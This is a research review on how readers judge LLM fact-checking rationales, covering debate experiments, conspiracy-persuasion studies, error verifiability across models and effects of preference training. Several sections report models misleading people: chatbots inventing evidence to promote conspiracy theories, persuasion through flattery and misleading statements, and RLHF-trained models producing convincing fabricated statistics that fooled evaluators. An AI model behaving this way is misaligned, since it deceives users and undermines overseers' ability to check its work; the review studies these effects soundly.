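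Readers did better when they could open the evidence with one click. In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) gave 208 people eight claims, each with an LLM's verdict and two evidence documents. For each claim, participants could use the verdict or say that more research was needed. They used 73% of the right verdicts and 36% of the wrong ones. One group saw explanations that argued for the verdict, another saw explanations of the model's uncertainty, and a control group saw a certainty score but no explanation. How often people used the verdicts didn't differ significantly between the groups. People who saw explanations that argued for the verdict used 39% of the wrong ones, compared with 36% in the control group.

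Almost two thirds of the participants opened both documents for every claim. But people in the control group opened all the documents 83% of the time, compared with only 55–57% for those given explanations. Readers seem to use explanations in place of some of their own checking, even when the evidence is available. The task was also fairly easy, because anyone in doubt could ask for more research instead of deciding whether the claim was true.

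The ratings from this experiment show that it is hard to measure how good an explanation seems to readers. On average, people rated the usefulness of explanations that argued for right verdicts at 5.47 out of 7, and those for wrong verdicts at 4.76. The difference was larger in the control group, at 5.16 and 4.24, although its "explanation" only restated the verdict and the certainty score. Since these people had no argument to judge, they were probably rating whether the verdict fitted the evidence. The same may be true of some ratings in the other groups, so the difference there doesn't establish that readers noticed the weaker arguments.

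### Hearing the other side

Readers without the evidence could instead see an explanation for each verdict. In the experiment by Si and colleagues, people who saw two opposed explanations were right on 56% of the claims that GPT-3.5 had got wrong, up from 35% with one explanation. But on the claims GPT-3.5 had got right, accuracy fell from 87% to 73%. People no longer had a single verdict to follow, so they had to choose between the two explanations.

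Readers often chose by comparing how convincing the two explanations were, as the truth advantage would require. They did this in 42% of cases, with comments such as "The refutation seems more logically sound." In another 27%, both explanations supported the same answer, although GPT-3.5 had been asked to argue for opposite ones. In systems such as L-Defense, a model compares the explanations instead.

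Comparing a defence of a claim with a refutation doesn't help readers when both state their facts with equal confidence. One false claim was that the baseball manager Joe Torre ranked third in history for wins. The refutation put him fifth, while the defence repeated that he was third and attributed this to Wikipedia. Readers could not tell from the two texts which rank was right, and the defence misled some of them.

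Based on the rates in the table, showing two explanations instead of one improves readers' overall accuracy only when the model is right on fewer than 60% of claims. For a model that is right 78% of the time, showing both would lower readers' accuracy by about 6 points. Showing both might still be worthwhile where following a wrong verdict does much more harm than doubting a right one.

#### Debates about stories

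The best-known evidence that arguing for the truth is easier comes from debates between LLMs. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024), pairs of models debated questions about science-fiction stories over three rounds. The debaters could read the story and support their answers with quotes. The judge couldn't read it, but a program marked which quotes really appeared in the text.

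The team measured persuasiveness with Elo ratings, which chess players use to compare strength. Debaters earned higher ratings when they had to defend the correct answer. This advantage was larger for more persuasive debaters, which suggests that skill at arguing is more useful for defending a correct answer than a wrong one.

With a single adviser, the result was the opposite. The adviser defended the right answer half the time and the wrong one half the time, and the judge could ask questions. As the team made advisers more persuasive, the judge's accuracy fell. If *r* is how often the judge accepts a right answer and *w* is how often it accepts a wrong one, then

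accuracy = ½*r* + ½(1 − *w*) = ½ + ½(*r* − *w*)

An adviser who could persuade the judge of anything would have *r* = *w* = 1, and the judge would be right half the time. So making an adviser more persuasive helps the judge only if *r* rises more than *w*, and here *w* rose more. In a debate, *r* and *w* can't both rise, because the judge has to pick one side.

GPT-4 Turbo was the judge in these tests of persuasiveness, so the results don't directly show how people would respond. The team also recruited human judges, who were right 88% of the time after debates, 78% with a single adviser and 60% with only the question. All of these results come from two-sided arguments about a story, with checked quotes. A reader who sees a single fact-checking rationale is in the same position as the judge with a single adviser.

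#### Debates about Covid claims

Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) came closer to fact-checking in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, which used 121 claims about Covid-19. They recruited 68 people, half with mainstream views about Covid and half with sceptical ones. Each person judged claims before and after talking either to one GPT-4o adviser or to two that argued for opposite verdicts. The advisers had relevant sources they could cite.

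People's accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% after debates. It fell from 61.4% to 60.0% with a single adviser, who was right about half the time. The benefit of debate over a single adviser was clear for people with mainstream views but not statistically significant for the sceptics.

Single advisers who were right persuaded people more easily than those who were wrong. Counting each session as a person, right advisers changed the minds of 75% of people who began by disagreeing with them (62 of 83), while wrong advisers changed the minds of 51% (71 of 140). But more people started out right than wrong, so wrong advisers had more people to convert. Overall, 71 people moved away from the truth and 62 towards it, so the average judgement didn't become more accurate.

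A single adviser could also make people more confident in their mistakes. Participants with mainstream views who were wrong both before and after the conversation became 20 points more confident with a single adviser, compared with 10 points after a debate. Rahman and colleagues used only judge models for climate claims, so the results for people cover only Covid claims.

### False statements that feel convincing

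The gap between how accurate an argument is and how good it seems is clearest in conversations about conspiracy theories. *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 3,996 Americans. Participants chose a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and rated their belief in it from 0 to 100. A chatbot then argued for or against the theory, and participants rated their belief again. An automated fact-check rated 91% of the theories false, so arguing for a theory usually meant arguing for the wrong side.

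In Study 1, the chatbot was a version of GPT-4o without its usual safeguards, and the researchers allowed it to invent evidence. Arguing for a theory raised belief by 13.6 points on average, and arguing against it lowered belief by 12.1. The difference between these effects wasn't significant (p = 0.23).

The chatbot's factual statements were less accurate when it argued for the conspiracy theories than when it argued against them. An LLM with web access scored the statements from 0 (false) to 100 (true), and the averages were 65.0 and 77.2 respectively. Yet participants rated the arguments for the theories as stronger, at 4.11 out of 5 compared with 3.84, and said those conversations contained more new information.

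The preference for the less accurate side may come from how the researchers chose the participants, who all half believed the theory. A chatbot that argued against it was also challenging their judgement. The preference didn't hold when the researchers pooled conversations from all four studies, using only those where the chatbot had followed its instructions. In that analysis, people's overall opinion of the chatbot was slightly better when it argued *against* the theories. This combined measure included argument strength, new information, impartiality and how collaborative the chatbot seemed. Even so, people's ratings are a poor guide to whether the statements are true.

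The more accurate arguments had no advantage in Study 2 either, although the gap in accuracy was wider. An ordinary version of GPT-4o averaged 67.5 for accuracy when it promoted theories and 87.0 when it argued against them. The average changes in belief were about equal, at 11.9 and 12.9 points.

#### What a truth requirement changes

In Study 3, the researchers told GPT-4o to use only accurate and truthful arguments. Its accuracy when promoting theories rose to 85.6, and it raised belief by less than before, 4.55 points. Arguing against the theories still lowered belief by 10.98 points, which gave the truth an advantage it hadn't had before.

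Some of the drop occurred because GPT-4o stopped following its instructions. In 14.8% of the conversations in which it was supposed to promote a theory, it didn't really try, and belief fell by 14.4 points. The average effect of the other conversations must then have been about

(4.55 + 0.148 × 14.4) / 0.852 ≈ 7.8 points

The fall from 11.9 to 7.8 comes from weaker persuasion, and the fall from 7.8 to 4.55 comes from the conversations where the chatbot didn't cooperate. By this estimate, a little over half of the overall drop came from the chatbot having to use better facts in its arguments, although Costello and colleagues attribute the drop largely to non-cooperation.

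Accurate statements could still mislead. Even in the quarter of conversations with the most accurate statements, promoting a theory raised belief in it by 10.7 points in Study 1, 11.5 in Study 2 and 5.1 in Study 3. A chatbot can mislead by selecting suggestive facts and leaving out their context, and checking each sentence separately wouldn't catch this.

#### Newer models and larger changes

Study 4 tested four newer models and again let them invent evidence. The table shows how far people moved, on average, towards the side the model had to argue for.

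| Model | Arguing for the theory | Arguing against it | False statements when arguing for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 23.2 points | 17.1 points | 41% |
| Grok 4 | 20.9 points | 18.5 points | 82% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 16.1 points | 25.3 points | 89% |
| GPT-5.2 | −14.0 points | Lowered belief | 4% |

GPT-5.2 usually argued against the theory regardless of its instructions, so its first figure is negative. Among the other three models, the one that made the fewest false statements raised belief the most. People may have noticed that some statements were false, but three models are far too few to tell.

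Two results suggest that the truth still had some advantage. In Study 1, 16% of people who heard the case against a theory moved by at least 40 points, compared with 7% of those who heard the case for it. The scale may explain part of this difference, because belief started at 55 on average and had more room to fall than to rise. In Study 4, participants also wrote mock social media posts. Conversations against a theory made them much less willing to share posts supporting it, while conversations for a theory had little effect on sharing. This difference appeared even among people whose beliefs hadn't moved in the chatbot's direction. Perhaps people are more careful about what they would say in public than about what they report believing.

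### What the reader already knows

People need some knowledge of a subject to recognise a false statement about it. Jones and colleagues tested this with questions about physics, probability, logic and general facts. Participants answered each question and rated their confidence. They then discussed five of the questions with an adviser, which was told to argue for a particular answer, correct or not.

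Experiment 1 ended with a question that the participant had little confidence in answering. GPT-4.5 persuaded people of false answers 82% of the time and true ones 76% of the time, but the difference wasn't significant. In Experiment 2, true answers again showed no persuasive advantage on such questions.

The truth advantage grew with people's confidence. Using data from all four experiments, the team estimated it at only about 1 percentage point when someone was 50% confident, but 17 points at 90%. Most of this increase came from people who were confident and right. Their estimated chance of being persuaded fell from 82% at 50% confidence to 60% at 90%. For people who were wrong, it fell only from 83% to 77%. Confidence therefore gave people little protection against persuasion unless it reflected knowledge.

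When the LLMs defended a false answer, 94% of their conversations contained a false statement, compared with 7% when they defended a true one. Yet people who were unsure were about equally likely to accept the false answer as the true one. When the team analysed the conversations' features together, only flattery and misleading statements predicted successful persuasion. This is a correlation, and human coders often disagreed about which statements were misleading, but it suggests that people weren't persuaded by factual quality.

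#### People against LLMs

Experiment 4 compared GPT-5 with human advisers, mostly on questions that participants had answered confidently. Human advisers succeeded 65% of the time when arguing for true answers and 33% when arguing for false ones, a clear truth advantage. GPT-5 succeeded 78% and 63% of the time, a gap that narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.060). The human advantage wasn't significantly larger than GPT-5's (p = 0.27), so the experiment doesn't show that only people benefit from arguing for the truth.

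A larger study, with 1,242 participants in total, also found that people lose more persuasiveness than LLMs do when arguing for a false answer. In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025) paid quiz takers for correct answers and paid human persuaders when the quiz taker chose the answer they were promoting. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was the persuader in other conversations. The quiz mixed trivia, illusions and forecasts.

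| Persuader | Quiz takers choosing a true answer it promoted | Quiz takers choosing a false answer it promoted |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 88.6% | 45.7% |
| Paid humans | 85.1% | 35.4% |

The gap between true and false answers overstates the advantage of arguing for the truth, because many quiz takers would have chosen the true answer anyway. If they ignored the persuader and were right with probability *q*, they would agree with a truthful persuader *q* of the time and with a deceptive one 1 − *q* of the time, a gap of 2*q* − 1. For *q* = 0.715, this is 43 points, the same as the gap for Claude. So if people working alone got about 71.5% right, Claude moved them as far toward true answers as toward false ones.

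Comparing Claude with the human persuaders avoids this problem, because the same kinds of people answered the same questions. Claude's lead over the humans was 3.5 points for true answers and 10.3 for false ones. Liu and colleagues suggest that Claude was more persuasive because its language expressed more conviction. That would make its arguments seem better without making them more accurate. Claude's advantage faded as people had more conversations with it during the quiz.

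#### Finding out who was right

Feedback can make up for some missing knowledge. In Experiment 3 by Jones and colleagues, the adviser got the first four questions either all right or all wrong. It then argued for a false answer to a question that the participant had confidently answered correctly. The table shows how often it succeeded.

| Adviser's record on the first four questions | With feedback after each answer | Without feedback |
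|---|---|---|
| Always right | 67% | 38% |
| Always wrong | 21% | 48% |

Without feedback, the difference between the advisers wasn't significant, so hearing four wrong arguments in a row hadn't made people reliably harder to mislead. With feedback, they became much warier, but they were judging the adviser by its record. The same feedback made people more likely to believe a false argument from an adviser that had always been right. Readers could similarly become more likely to believe the rare mistakes of a fact-checking system that is usually correct.

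The experiment also provides some evidence that arguments themselves can help people recognise the truth. Some participants saw only a hint such as "The correct answer is A", without reasons. On the first four questions, among people who disagreed with the advice and received no feedback, these hints persuaded 25% when right and 32% when wrong. Conversations persuaded 81% when right and 48% when wrong. So the reasons seem to have helped people tell right answers from wrong ones, at least on questions where they already had strong views. But this result was exploratory, and each adviser was always right or always wrong on these questions, so it is hard to separate the effect of a true argument from that of the adviser's earlier behaviour.

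### Which setting is closest to reading a fact-check?

Several of these results seem to conflict because the studies used different settings. LLMs argued better for the truth than for falsehoods in debates about stories, but not in conversations about conspiracy theories. The debaters faced an opponent and couldn't pass off an invented quote as a checked one. The chatbots in the first two conspiracy studies faced no opponent and could make up evidence. When GPT-4o had to use accurate statements, the truth gained an advantage in conspiracy conversations too.

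The conspiracy studies also agree with the advice experiments more than they first appear to. Costello and colleagues recruited only people who were unsure, with belief ratings between 25 and 75, and Jones and colleagues found almost no truth advantage among such people. The Covid study recruited people with established views on the pandemic, and advisers who were right persuaded them more often than advisers who were wrong.

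Access to the source may explain why written explanations made people less careful in one 2026 study but had no clear effect in another. In the first, the participants who accepted too many extracted facts had an LLM's justification but no article. In the experiment by Warren and colleagues, everyone had the evidence documents in the same window. The older result from Si and colleagues fits this less well, because participants still followed many wrong explanations when they had ten passages to check. However, those passages averaged 188 words each, which is a lot to read, and the claims had been written to fool people.

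Someone who looks up the claim about Marlow Bay probably doesn't know how many libraries the town has. They will usually see one rationale, may not open the council's report, and are unlikely to find out later whether the verdict was right. In all these respects, they resemble the participants who were worst at noticing a weak case. A difference of a few tenths of a point on ChatGPT's five-point scale probably wouldn't help them much.

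The conspiracy experiments measured how accurate the statements were, how strong people found the arguments and how much their beliefs changed. A similar experiment could measure the same three things for fact-checking rationales. Each reader would see one rationale about an unfamiliar claim, arguing for either the right or the wrong verdict. Half the readers would also get the source passages, to test whether people judge an argument differently when they can check it.

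## Do more capable models write rationales that expose their own errors?

A better model could help readers by making fewer mistakes or by writing so clearly that its mistakes stand out. Newer models make fewer mistakes, but the ones that remain seem harder to spot. The main evidence comes from Zhu and colleagues, who worked with mathematics problems and factual questions, not with claims to be fact-checked.

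### Scoring a rationale by the errors it exposes

The score for error verifiability, v_bal, averages a rater's accuracy with the rationale over four groups of answers, sorted by whether the answer is right and whether the rater judged it correctly without the rationale. It is easier to interpret if we pair the groups. Let *W* be the average for the two groups of wrong answers and *R* the average for the two groups of right answers:

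v_bal = ½(*W* + *R*)

*W* is roughly how often the rater catches an error, and *R* is roughly how often the rater accepts a right answer. If a model is right 90% of the time, a rater who accepts everything is 90% accurate but has a v_bal of only 0.5, because *W* is 0. A more careful rater might catch half the errors and reject one right answer in ten. That rater's accuracy is lower, at 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 86%, but v_bal is higher, at (0.5 + 0.9)/2 = 0.70. Plain accuracy ranks the first rater higher, which is the wrong order if the goal is to catch errors.

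A rationale shouldn't get much credit for exposing an error that was obvious from the answer alone. Half of *W* therefore comes from errors that the rater missed at first, however rare they are. A good rationale could help most with these errors.

### Nineteen students and three judge models

Most of the ratings came from three judge models: GPT-4.1-mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. To see whether people judge similarly, the team recruited 19 students who had passed a test of spotting mistakes in LLM answers. The students judged answers to 40 competition mathematics problems, and half of the answers were wrong. Each student saw eight answers without a rationale and eight with one, and had about three minutes per answer and no scratch paper.

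The students were right 83.6% of the time without rationales and 80.9% with them. With only about 150 judgements of each kind, the standard error of the difference is over 4 points, so the rationales may have had no effect, but there is no sign that they helped. Perhaps students who could work out the answer themselves had little to gain from reading the model's rationales.

When the judge models had to reply at once, their accuracy rose from 55.0% on bare answers to 84.8% on answers with rationales. When they could reason first, they reached 85.0% on bare answers and 90.8% on answers with rationales. For the rest of the study, Zhu and colleagues let the judges reason about bare answers but made them reply at once when they had a rationale, because these settings matched the students best. The scores below may therefore understate how many errors a judge would catch if it could reason about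 the rationale before replying.

### Fewer errors, but harder to see

Seven models each answered 200 questions from each of five benchmarks: GSM8K (school arithmetic), MATH500 (competition mathematics), MMLU and MMLU-Pro (academic multiple choice) and TruthfulQA (questions that tend to elicit confident mistakes). On most benchmarks, the more accurate models tended to have lower scores. The table shows the results for MMLU, with *W* and *R* calculated from the four group scores.

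| Model | Accuracy | *W* (wrong answers) | *R* (right answers) | v_bal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 7B | 56% | 0.66 | 0.65 | 0.65 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 62% | 0.49 | 0.77 | 0.63 |
| Tulu 3.1 8B | 63% | 0.58 | 0.72 | 0.65 |
| Qwen3 8B | 71% | 0.50 | 0.78 | 0.64 |
| Grok-4 | 72% | 0.14 | 0.94 | 0.54 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 77% | 0.26 | 0.92 | 0.59 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 83% | 0.16 | 0.96 | 0.56 |

The judges accepted most of what the three largest models wrote, whether it was right or wrong. With Grok-4 and DeepSeek-V3, they did only slightly better than a rater who accepts everything.

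This doesn't mean readers would be better off with a weaker model. If a model is right with probability *a* and a reader catches a share *d* of its errors, the share of all its answers that are wrong but accepted is

(1 − *a*)(1 − *d*)

If we use *W* for *d*, which assumes that hard-to-spot and easy-to-spot errors are equally common, this comes to about 15% for OLMo and 14% for DeepSeek-V3. DeepSeek-V3 made fewer than half as many errors, but the judges would have believed about as many of its errors as of OLMo's. On GSM8K, the same calculation gives 10% for OLMo and 3% for DeepSeek-V3, so the gain in accuracy easily outweighs the loss in verifiability.

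The mathematics results for the strongest models are shaky because these models made so few mistakes. DeepSeek-V3 was right on 98.5% of MATH500, or the equivalent of three wrong answers in 200. If the answer key were wrong on one of them, a judge that correctly accepted the model's answer would count as fooled. Llama 4 Maverick is also an exception to the pattern, with 90% accuracy on MATH500 and the highest v_bal of all seven models (0.833). One possible reason is that the grading counted unfinished responses as wrong, and a judge can easily see that a response breaks off. The MMLU results rest on many more errors, so I would give them more weight.

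#### The same problems, solved by stronger and weaker models

Strong models mostly fail on hard questions, which a judge may not be able to answer either, so the low scores could reflect the questions rather than the writing. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) dealt with much of this objection in *Variation in Verification*. They had 15 models solve problems and judge one another's solutions, and compared error detection only on problems that every model had got wrong at least once.

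Strong models' errors were harder to catch. In mathematics, Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of the wrong solutions by Llama 3.1 8B but only 17% of those by Qwen3-32B. The pattern also held for knowledge questions and reasoning in ordinary language. Weak models often contradicted themselves, whereas strong models made an early mistake, such as missing a case, and then reasoned consistently from it. Another LLM checked the solutions for surface errors and found fewer as the solvers improved.

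Readers in the experiment by Si and colleagues relied most on self-contradictions when they rejected a wrong explanation, so stronger models may be removing the clue that people use most. Using a stronger model as the judge may not compensate, since GPT-4o improved the results on strong models' solutions only slightly more than a 7-billion-parameter model did.

*Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable* (Zhou, Schellaert et al., 2024) compared early and later models from the GPT, LLaMA and BLOOM families. The early models often avoided a question, while the larger, further-trained ones more often gave a sensible-looking wrong answer. On difficult questions, human supervisors frequently overlooked these errors.

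### What preference training changes

Zhu and colleagues suspect that part of the problem comes from how developers train models after pre-training. They followed Tulu and OLMo 2 through several stages, including supervised fine-tuning, where a model learns to imitate example answers, and direct preference optimisation (DPO), where it learns from pairs of answers to favour the preferred one. On GSM8K, DPO cut Tulu's score on hard-to-spot errors from 0.717 to 0.602. The team attributes this drop to preference training making all answers more fluent, including the wrong ones, which removes cues that a rater could have used.

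That one drop is weak evidence. The score recovered to 0.656 in the released model, and elsewhere in the paper the same model scores 0.506 and 0.424 for the same group on the same benchmark. So the score evidently varies by more than the drop.

The full results give better support. They compare the fine-tuned and DPO versions of two models on four benchmarks. In all eight comparisons, *W* fell after DPO, by 0.04 on average, and *R* rose, by 0.07 on average. The judges had become more willing to accept answers of both kinds, which is what more fluent writing would produce. The overall score fell only on GSM8K and rose slightly on the other three benchmarks.

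Training as a whole seems to help more than Zhu and colleagues suggest. They describe v_bal as changing little, but it rose by 0.05 to 0.13 from the pre-trained to the released model in all eight comparisons. These increases are at least as large as most of the gains they later count as successes for their own remedies. The increases came mostly from raters accepting more correct answers.

Accuracy also rose with DPO, so the remaining errors may have been on harder questions. But the MMLU-Pro result is hard to explain this way, because OLMo's accuracy barely changed (25.9% to 27.3%) while *W* fell from 0.765 to 0.719.

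A study of writing style suggests the same. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) compared a model before and after reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model to produce answers that people rate highly. After RLHF, more than 80% of the model's responses received the top rating. On one benchmark, they also contained more empty rhetoric, weasel words, unverified claims and paltering (misleading people with true statements).

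#### Did human feedback teach models to mislead?

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested the effect on people in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model to pick one of two answers to a question about a long passage and argue for it, using a reward model that imitates human ratings to score the arguments. They trained another model to write short computer programs and rewarded it when its programs passed two simple tests. Human evaluators then had three minutes to judge each answer, with the passage in front of them, or ten minutes to judge each program.

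| Task | Wrong outputs accepted before training | Wrong outputs accepted after training |
|---|---|---|
| Questions, reward model trained on ratings of arguments | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions, reward model trained on general preferences | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The models got hardly any better at the tasks after the training, but their arguments became more persuasive. Before it, a model might start out defending answer A and end up defending B. Afterwards, its arguments were consistent, its fallacies were subtler and its invented evidence was more convincing. In one case, a trained model made up statistics about the economic benefits of open-access publishing, and an evaluator cited them as a reason to agree.

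The training behind these results had serious flaws, so they support the explanation by Zhu and colleagues less strongly than they appear to. In ICLR Blogposts' *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the code and found that the reward model never saw the passage, so it couldn't tell which answer was correct. The model in training saw only the beginning of the passage, which in about 86–88% of cases didn't contain enough information to answer the question. Under these conditions, the model could hardly learn to answer correctly and could mainly learn to sound correct.

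Chandna and colleagues repeated the training with general preferences, using a newer model and the full passages. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, and the model no longer gained reward at the expense of accuracy. Switching to the newer model was enough to remove that problem, even with the shortened passages, so the original result seems fragile. They didn't repeat the experiment with human evaluators or retrain the other two models. They accept that training on human approval creates an incentive to mislead people, and dispute only how strongly this experiment shows it.

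The flawed set-up still resembles a real risk for fact-checking. Judge models often rate rationales for soundness or persuasiveness, and these ratings may not depend on whether the evidence supports each statement. Training a model to raise such ratings would reward much the same thing that Wen and colleagues rewarded. When they rewarded correct answers instead, the model misled people far less often.

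### Two remedies that add information

Zhu and colleagues also tried to improve rationales after a model had written them, without changing the answer. Two methods worked, and both add information the original rationale lacked.

Reflect-and-rephrase is for mathematics:

1. Collect several alternative responses to the same question.
2. Have a model compare them with the main response, noting where the answers or steps differ and which steps are probably wrong.
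3. Have the model rewrite the rationale so that it flags likely errors and states doubtful steps tentatively.

The 8-billion-parameter Tulu did the comparing and rewriting. The method raised v_bal by 0.024 to 0.083 on GSM8K and MATH500 for all three models tested. On factual questions, the effect ranged from a gain of 0.036 to a loss of 0.069. Disagreement between several attempts often reveals a calculation error, but each statement in a factual answer needs checking against something outside the text. A model that has learned a wrong date may repeat it in every attempt.

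For factual questions, the team used oracle-rephrase:

1. Extract every checkable statement from the rationale.
2. Have a stronger model label each statement correct, incorrect or not verifiable.
3. Rewrite the rationale with a visible note after each statement that is incorrect or couldn't be verified.

This raised v_bal by 0.026 to 0.086 on MMLU and TruthfulQA. The "oracle" was Claude Sonnet 4.5, which can be wrong. In the most successful case, Llama 3.1 8B on MMLU, the score on hard-to-spot errors rose only from 0.293 to 0.509, so the judges still accepted about half of these errors even when they had the notes.

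It's also unclear how much the rationale itself contributed. Claude saw the question and the whole response, so its notes could pass on its opinion of the final answer. It would be useful to give the judges Claude's overall verdict without the annotated text. If they did just as well, the gain would come from having a second, better model rather than from a better rationale.

Changing only the style of the rationales did not reliably improve v_bal. Numbered steps, formal prose and a shorter version all lowered it on GSM8K for every model, by as much as 0.080. Shortening lowered it most, perhaps because a number that appears twice gives the reader a second chance to notice an inconsistency. On MMLU, the same changes raised v_bal slightly, by up to 0.043, and elsewhere the results were mixed.

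### Why hedging did little

A rationale could instead include a warning when the model's confidence is low. To test this, Zhu and colleagues ranked responses by the model's confidence and rewrote the least confident ones to sound uncertain. They measured confidence in three ways: the probability of the words in the response, a confidence score the model produced, and the probability it assigned to "True" when asked whether its answer was correct.

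In tests that varied the share of hedged responses from none to all, hedging everything or nothing worked best in most cases, and the gain was typically below 0.02. If low confidence were a good sign of error, the best share would be somewhere in between.

*Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (Yona, Geva and Matias, 2026) explains why even calibrated confidence scores may not show which answers are wrong. A model that reports 60% confidence in every answer and is right 60% of the time is perfectly calibrated, but its right and wrong answers get the same score. Researchers use AUROC to measure discrimination, or how well the scores separate right answers from wrong ones. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer gets a higher confidence score than a randomly chosen wrong one, so guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. On realistic factual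 questions, published values are mostly between 0.70 and 0.85.

In a simulation with an AUROC of 0.71, a model that was wrong 25% of the time had to withhold 52% of its right answers to bring its error rate down to 5%. With an AUROC of 0.85, it had to withhold about 28%. Hedging has the same problem, because a warning that covers most of the errors also covers many right answers.

Preference training may weaken the signal further. In *Know When You're Wrong* (2026), supervised fine-tuning gave a small Qwen3 model well-calibrated confidence, while DPO and reinforcement learning made its calibration worse. In most of the DPO pairs, the preferred response was correct and the other was wrong, so a preference for polished prose can't be the only cause of overconfidence. *Forward versus Backward* (2026) found that a model flagged 67.8% of its own errors before DPO and about 45% afterwards.

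*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024) reports a more encouraging experiment with people. Matching the wording of explanations to the model's confidence helped them tell right answers from wrong ones, bringing them closer to the model's own ability to do so. This fits the simulation, because better wording can convey the information a model has about its errors but can't add to it. The judges in the study by Zhu and colleagues already had the rationale and their own knowledge, so a weak signal may have added little.

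### What carries over to fact-checking

Unlike these tasks, a fact-check usually cites evidence, so checking the source may reveal an error that isn't visible in the text. But readers often can't work out the answer themselves, the way the mathematics students could. Fact-checking is closer to the factual questions, where the large models' errors were very hard to spot, at least for judges without access to sources.

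If several rationales for the Marlow Bay claim disagreed about how many branches closed, reflect-and-rephrase could reveal the disagreement. But if the search had missed the council report, all the rationales would share the same gap. Oracle-rephrase needs a model that can reliably tell true statements from false ones, which is already the goal of automated fact-checking. It makes most sense when the second checker has better evidence or is much stronger than the first.

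The measure is easy to apply to fact-checking, since a verdict is right or wrong just as an answer is. Computing *W* and *R* separately for true and false claims could also test whether readers see the difference between them that ChatGPT's ratings suggest. In the L-Defense study, correct refutations scored lower than correct defences, so readers should reject more of the right verdicts on false claims, which would lower *R* for those claims. Wrong-side rationales scored about the same for both kinds of claim, so *W* should hardly differ.

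## Can comparing the case for and the case against reveal which claims are false?

A reader usually sees one rationale, but systems such as L-Defense and CRAVE generate one for each possible verdict and compare them. If the correct verdict is easier to argue for, its rationale should usually be the better one.

The cases for and against a claim contain useful information about the verdict, but the systems that use it best have a judge trained on labelled claims. LLMs that simply read both texts and choose a verdict do much worse, sometimes worse than when they see only the claim. Trained judges may also pick up cues that have little to do with how strong the arguments are.

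The version that needs the least compute uses a single prompt to produce both arguments and the verdict. One of the prompts in *Rethinking Verbalized Confidence for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) has a judge model write a "True because" section and a "False because" section, each with quotes from the source, before it answers. The methods below separate these steps and differ mainly in what makes the final decision.

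### Testing whether the model stands by its explanations

In *Maieutic Prompting*, Jung, Welleck and colleagues (2022) began with a basic problem. GPT-3 accepted the statement that one comes before zero and also the statement that one comes after zero. An explanation from such a model is worth little unless the model sticks to it, so their method checks for this:

1. Have the model explain three times why the claim is true and three times why it is false.
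2. Ask the model whether each explanation is true, and then whether its negation is true. An explanation passes if the two answers are opposites.
3. If an explanation fails, have the model argue for and against that explanation, and test the new arguments in the same way. Drop any branch that still ends in a statement on which the model contradicts itself.
4. Find the combination of true and false statements that best fits everything left.

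The last step needs weights. The weight of an explanation E depends on how much more readily the model accepts E than its negation:

w = (p(true | E) − p(true | not E)) / (p(true | E) + p(true | not E))

For example, suppose a model is checking the claim that Captain Kirk is part of *Star Wars* (the probabilities here are invented). To argue that the claim is false, it writes that Kirk is a character in *Star Trek*. It accepts this explanation with probability 0.95 and its negation with probability 0.05, so the explanation's weight is the difference, 0.9. To argue that the claim is true, it writes that Kirk commands a ship in a *Star Wars* film, with probabilities of 0.65 and 0.35 and a weight of 0.3. A small model trained to recognise when one sentence implies or contradicts another links both explanations to the claim. Calling the claim true would mean rejecting the explanation with weight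 0.9, while calling it false would mean rejecting only the one with weight 0.3, so the solver chooses "false".

On a set of common-sense statements, the method was right 72.5% of the time, compared with 61.4% for a majority vote over many chains of reasoning. On factual statements about people and things, it was right 85.2% of the time, compared with 75.4% for the next-best prompting method.

Most of the gain on the common-sense statements came from the extra checking. When Jung and colleagues allowed only the first layer of explanations, accuracy was 61.3%, no better than the majority vote. Accuracy fell by only about 4 points when the model explained freely instead of being assigned each answer in turn, and by about 7 when GPT-3's own probabilities replaced the small trained model.

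Consistency doesn't guarantee truth, because a model can be consistently wrong. Explanations can also be true when the final answer is wrong. Six experts examined explanations that the solver had accepted. When the final answer was wrong, 42% of these explanations were entirely factual, and 23% clearly pointed to the correct answer. Many of these questions had no clear-cut answer.

### Letting a small trained model decide

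In L-Defense and CRAVE, the small model that makes the final decision is RoBERTa. It learns from claims whose verdicts are already known.

In L-Defense, RoBERTa receives the claim, the rationale for "false" and the rationale for "true", always in that order, and classifies the claim as "false", "half" or "true". Wang and colleagues trained it on 1,612 RAWFC claims and report a macro-F1 (the average of the F1 scores for the separate verdicts) of 61.2% with rationales from ChatGPT and 60.1% with rationales from Llama 2. The best earlier system, a Llama model trained on claims and web evidence, reached 55.7%. On LIAR-RAW, which has six verdicts, the lead was only about 1 point (31.4% against 30.4%).

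These scores are the best of ten runs, so they overstate L-Defense's typical performance. When another team reran the Llama 2 version, it scored 56% on RAWFC and 29% on LIAR-RAW, which removes almost all of its lead.

Telling the LLM which verdict to argue for seems to help a little. When Wang and colleagues stopped doing this but still gave it separate evidence for each side, macro-F1 fell from 60.1% to 56.0%, about the same loss as in the maieutic experiment.

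CRAVE works on claims that require several facts, and it does more before the judge gets involved:

1. An LLM works out what vague references in the claim mean and lists the people, places and things involved.
2. The system fetches the opening paragraphs of each one's Wikipedia page, plus other paragraphs that share words with the claim.
3. The LLM writes a rationale for "true" and one for "false", each covering four kinds of analysis.
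4. The LLM reads both rationales and makes a first guess.
5. RoBERTa reads the claim with each rationale separately, starting with the one the LLM preferred, and gives the final verdict.

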